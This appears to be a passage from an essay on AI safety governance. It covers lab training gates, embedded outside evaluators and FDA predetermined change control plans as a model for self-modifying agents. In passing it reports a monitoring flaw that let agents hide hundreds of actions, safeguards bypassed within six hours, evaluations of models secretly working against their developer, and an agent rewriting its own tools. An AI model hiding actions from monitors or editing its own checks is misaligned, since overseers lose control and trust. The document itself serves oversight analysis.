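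The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and not a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers public models, but internal ones only in some cases, although a model can change the company's own systems long before its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) closes part of this gap. It describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also decided to run frontier training without live internet access. But the post says only that the advisory group "may" review these decisions.

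In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause development. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised to halt development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory mainly changes who is in front, and that the least cautious developers could catch up. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This argument has some force, because a careful company that falls behind has less influence over what the others build. But if every company adopted the same condition, each could wait for the others to stop first. In OpenAI's proposal, a run's safety case doesn't depend on what competitors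 do, although OpenAI also wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose ground.

Critics doubt that the companies' written reasoning is good enough to support such decisions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

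David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, thinks that new rules alone won't solve the problem. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames a culture in which the company rushes from one launch to the next. He wants AI laboratories to have redundant protection against human error, as nuclear plants do. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its practices.

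### What outside evaluators can see

For a long time, outsiders could test a model before release but had no say in whether it was released. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around all its safeguards within six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes this as a company grading its own homework. The article claims that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether the model was safe, not that it was unsafe.

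Evaluators who work inside a company could learn more. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its monitoring of agents. The researchers found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This is good evidence that outsiders find faults that insiders miss. OpenAI reported that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that the company had the right to redact.

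In September Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, after Anthropic had announced a similar plan. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
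| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A second study of monitoring still awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but it can't ask for them just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. That is an improvement on the summer pilot.

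The strongest objections concern how freely the evaluators can investigate. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen them over time. Companies also legitimately worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, but a list of approved employees restricts what evaluators can learn about safety as well as about trade secrets.

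### Which gates were binding

The pauses and the cancelled release show that OpenAI's gates could stop things it had planned to do, but the company could lift any of these gates on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own conditions for resuming and decided when they had met them. A senior leader's veto binds the training team, but the company can rewrite the rule that grants the veto, as Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause.

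Outsiders could verify some of these decisions much more easily than others. Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, but few people outside OpenAI could have known whether its training runs had really stopped. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The number of incidents is also disputed. California alleges in a lawsuit filed in November that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

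On 1 December OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set threshold. It left open who would enforce the limits. Its preferred measure is perplexity, combined with other tests. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The published values also come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

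The four November evaluations could verify some of OpenAI's claims about its models, but thezvi notes that none of them examines whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI's guidelines do call for auditors with enough access to check a safety case. Those auditors could also count how often a dissent report or a veto stopped or changed a run, which would help show whether a gate rejects unsafe runs or only records their approval.

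## Changes approved in advance by regulators

Medical-device regulators already deal with a limited form of self-modification, because software that reads scans or monitors patients often improves when its maker retrains it on new data. In the US, a maker must generally go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker seek approval for certain later changes along with the device itself. If the maker follows the plan, it can release those changes without another review.

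Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022 and made them optional for manufacturers. FDA finalized its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued a new final version in August 2025 that keeps the same three parts. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, but an authorized plan is part of the device's legal authorization.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the planned changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another brand of scanner, and adapting the device to a particular group within the original patient population. The device must keep its intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device,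 whether software or a person makes each change, and whether every device receives the same change or each hospital gets its own version.

The second part is the protocol for testing and releasing the changes, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and update devices in use. The maker has to keep test data separate from training data and set the pass marks in advance. FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one. Comparing with the original makes it harder for small tolerated losses to build up over many updates, which is also the purpose of Lonkar's fixed reference version.

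If a change fails its test, the protocol should require the maker to record the failure and withhold the change. The maker may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable for a problem like a corrupted data file, but a maker that interpreted it loosely could keep testing until a bad version passed by luck.

The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. This is sensible because Zhang, Liu and colleagues found harness updates that were unsafe only in combination. A short list also keeps the number of combinations manageable. Five planned changes can combine in only 26 ways, while a typical agent's harness has thousands of pairs and triples.

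A maker can improve the device under the plan, but it will generally need FDA's approval before changing the plan itself, for instance by lowering a pass mark.

### Automatic updates, monitoring and rollback

The guidance allows plans for devices that update themselves, including devices that learn continuously. FDA recognizes that automatic updates add complexity and weighs the benefits and risks of each device. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change and encourages them to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. The guidance sets no general limit on how far or how often a device may change itself.

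Where applicable, the protocol should also explain how the maker will monitor the device in real use. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the August 2025 edition of the guidance calls for monitoring plans that cover triggers, frequency and rollback. The maker proposes the details, and FDA's reviewers decide whether they are adequate. By law, FDA can also require a plan to include notification if the device does not work as intended.

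Rolling back to an earlier classifier corrects future readings, but a patient whose cancer the newer version missed still has a wrong result. The maker would need a record of the version used for each patient so that doctors could repeat the affected examinations.

### A retrained image classifier

The FDA's webinar *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Doctors use it with a drug that makes the cancers easier to see. The authorized plan allows the maker to retrain the software for speed, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers the system highlights) and specificity (the share of harmless tissue it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels.

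The FDA's example doesn't give the required performance levels, so suppose the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 90% for sensitivity and 84% for specificity. The retrained version is 20% faster. On new test images, it highlights 376 of 400 cancers (94% sensitivity) and leaves 870 of 1,000 harmless areas unmarked (87% specificity). The intervals start at about 91% and 85%, so the version passes and the maker can release it.

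| Proposed change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retraining, with both limits met | The maker releases the change and documents it |
| Retraining, with 94 of only 100 cancers highlighted | The interval starts at about 87%, so the maker does not release the change |
| Use with a different dose of the drug | The maker needs a new FDA authorization |
| A lower limit for sensitivity | The maker needs FDA's approval for a new plan |
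| Recommending a treatment | The maker needs a new authorization, because the intended use has changed |

FDA gives the different dose as an example of a change outside the plan. The plan doesn't mention it, and it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new dose might change how cancers look in the images, in which case the old tests would no longer be good evidence.

The second row shows why the statistical method has to be part of the plan. The measured sensitivity is 94% in both cases, but 100 cancers are too few to show that the true figure is above 90%.

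As with PACE, the risk of error grows with repeated updates. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test. If the maker tried 20 such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. A device that retrained itself every week could test 20 versions in five months, so an automatic plan needs to limit the total error across updates as well as the error in each test.

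### The record of authorized plans

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The study groups the plans by specialty and country, so it doesn't show how many cover retraining and how many cover other changes, such as new scanners.

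*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a plan being used to update Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. These conditions are stricter than those of many of the experimental gates for AI agents, though they cover a single, well-defined task.

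Neither study links plans to safety outcomes such as recalls, injuries or missed diagnoses. The case for plans therefore rests on their design, and good outcome data would be hard to get from so few devices. Even if none of the 28 devices had a serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. A comparison with the other 140 devices could also mislead, because makers that choose to write a plan may be more careful or work on simpler devices. A better study would follow individual updates and compare those made under a plan with those that FDA reviewed separately.

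### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the US leaves medical AI to the FDA, while the EU's AI Act sets rules for continual learning in all high-risk applications. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

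The exception works much like an FDA plan. The documentation has to describe the planned changes and the technical means of keeping the system within the rules. But the Act doesn't set out an equivalent of FDA's protocol for testing changes, which includes separate test data and a rule for failed changes.

For systems that keep learning, Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to address any such feedback loops. For example, if doctors take tissue samples only from areas that a classifier highlights, the cancers it misses never receive a correct label, so retraining on the new data can reinforce the blind spot. Tests built from those data would miss the problem too. The provider could reduce the risk by having doctors also examine a random sample of unmarked areas.

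These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Assessors have therefore not yet shown in practice how strictly they will read "fixed at the first assessment". *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that makers of medical AI agents will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the existing device rules. It also says that lawyers have not settled who is accountable when an agent acts without a human in the loop.

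### A promise with legal force

An authorized FDA plan commits a device maker to a procedure, including a statistical test, for making a bounded set of changes. It also makes the maker responsible for the result. Unlike a company's voluntary commitment to pause training, the plan has legal force. FDA warns that deviating from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court injunction.

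FDA doesn't review each change before release, and this is the weak point. The maker runs the tests, decides whether the change passed and keeps the records. A regulator can look at those records later, but by then patients may already have used a version that should have failed. The tests also miss any problem they don't measure. In the imaging example, sensitivity and specificity cover the main ways the software can harm a patient, so the plan can be short.

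### Whether open-ended self-modification could qualify

A plan doesn't have to predict the exact result of a change. FDA accepts retraining of neural networks even though nobody knows in advance what weights it will produce. The plan instead specifies the data, the training method, the limits on performance and the intended use. One could argue that the same approach should work for an agent that rewrites its own prompts and tools, with the plan allowing any rewrite that passed the tests.

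According to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, FDA's draft guidance for devices of all kinds, by contrast, says that a plan should contain only a few specific changes, rather than every change a maker might make. A plan that permitted any useful rewrite would fail this standard more clearly than a long list would.

More fundamentally, the tests for an agent cover much less of what can go wrong. The deletion tool from the earlier example would satisfy a plan that let the agent rewrite its tools if its success rate didn't fall. It would violate a plan that let the agent rewrite its test tools but barred every tool from deleting records or connecting to a live database. An operator could enforce the second plan through access permissions, without predicting what the agent would write. Some self-modification could therefore qualify for advance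 approval if the plan restricted what the changed system can access as well as setting a minimum level of performance. Changes to the permissions, the tests or the plan itself would still need outside approval. But a system confined this way is no longer open-ended, and it couldn't make some of the improvements its designers hoped for.

FDA is considering the problem for devices built on generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, which notes that such devices can change through their model, prompts, guardrails or orchestration logic (the code that coordinates their steps). These characteristics can make it harder to confine a device to its intended use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that makers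 may have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. The *Masked Erosion* experiments support this concern, since harnesses that were safe with one model caused harm with another. The discussion paper is not policy and doesn't change what FDA expects today.

A further gap appears when an AI system chooses the changes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) observes that FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for validating a language model that acts as a judge, and that the discussion paper doesn't say what evidence is needed for a change selected by such a judge. The 2026 paper proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such change under the plan's protocol. This would help catch errors that related models share, but it would slow down a system that changes every day.

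One idea in the discussion paper is to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would allow changes that nobody can describe in advance, but it would depend heavily on monitoring, which is the weakest method for detecting rare harms. A device that examined 200 patients a day would take two and a half years to reach the 185,000 uses required in the earlier canary example, and a self-modifying device would have changed many times by then.
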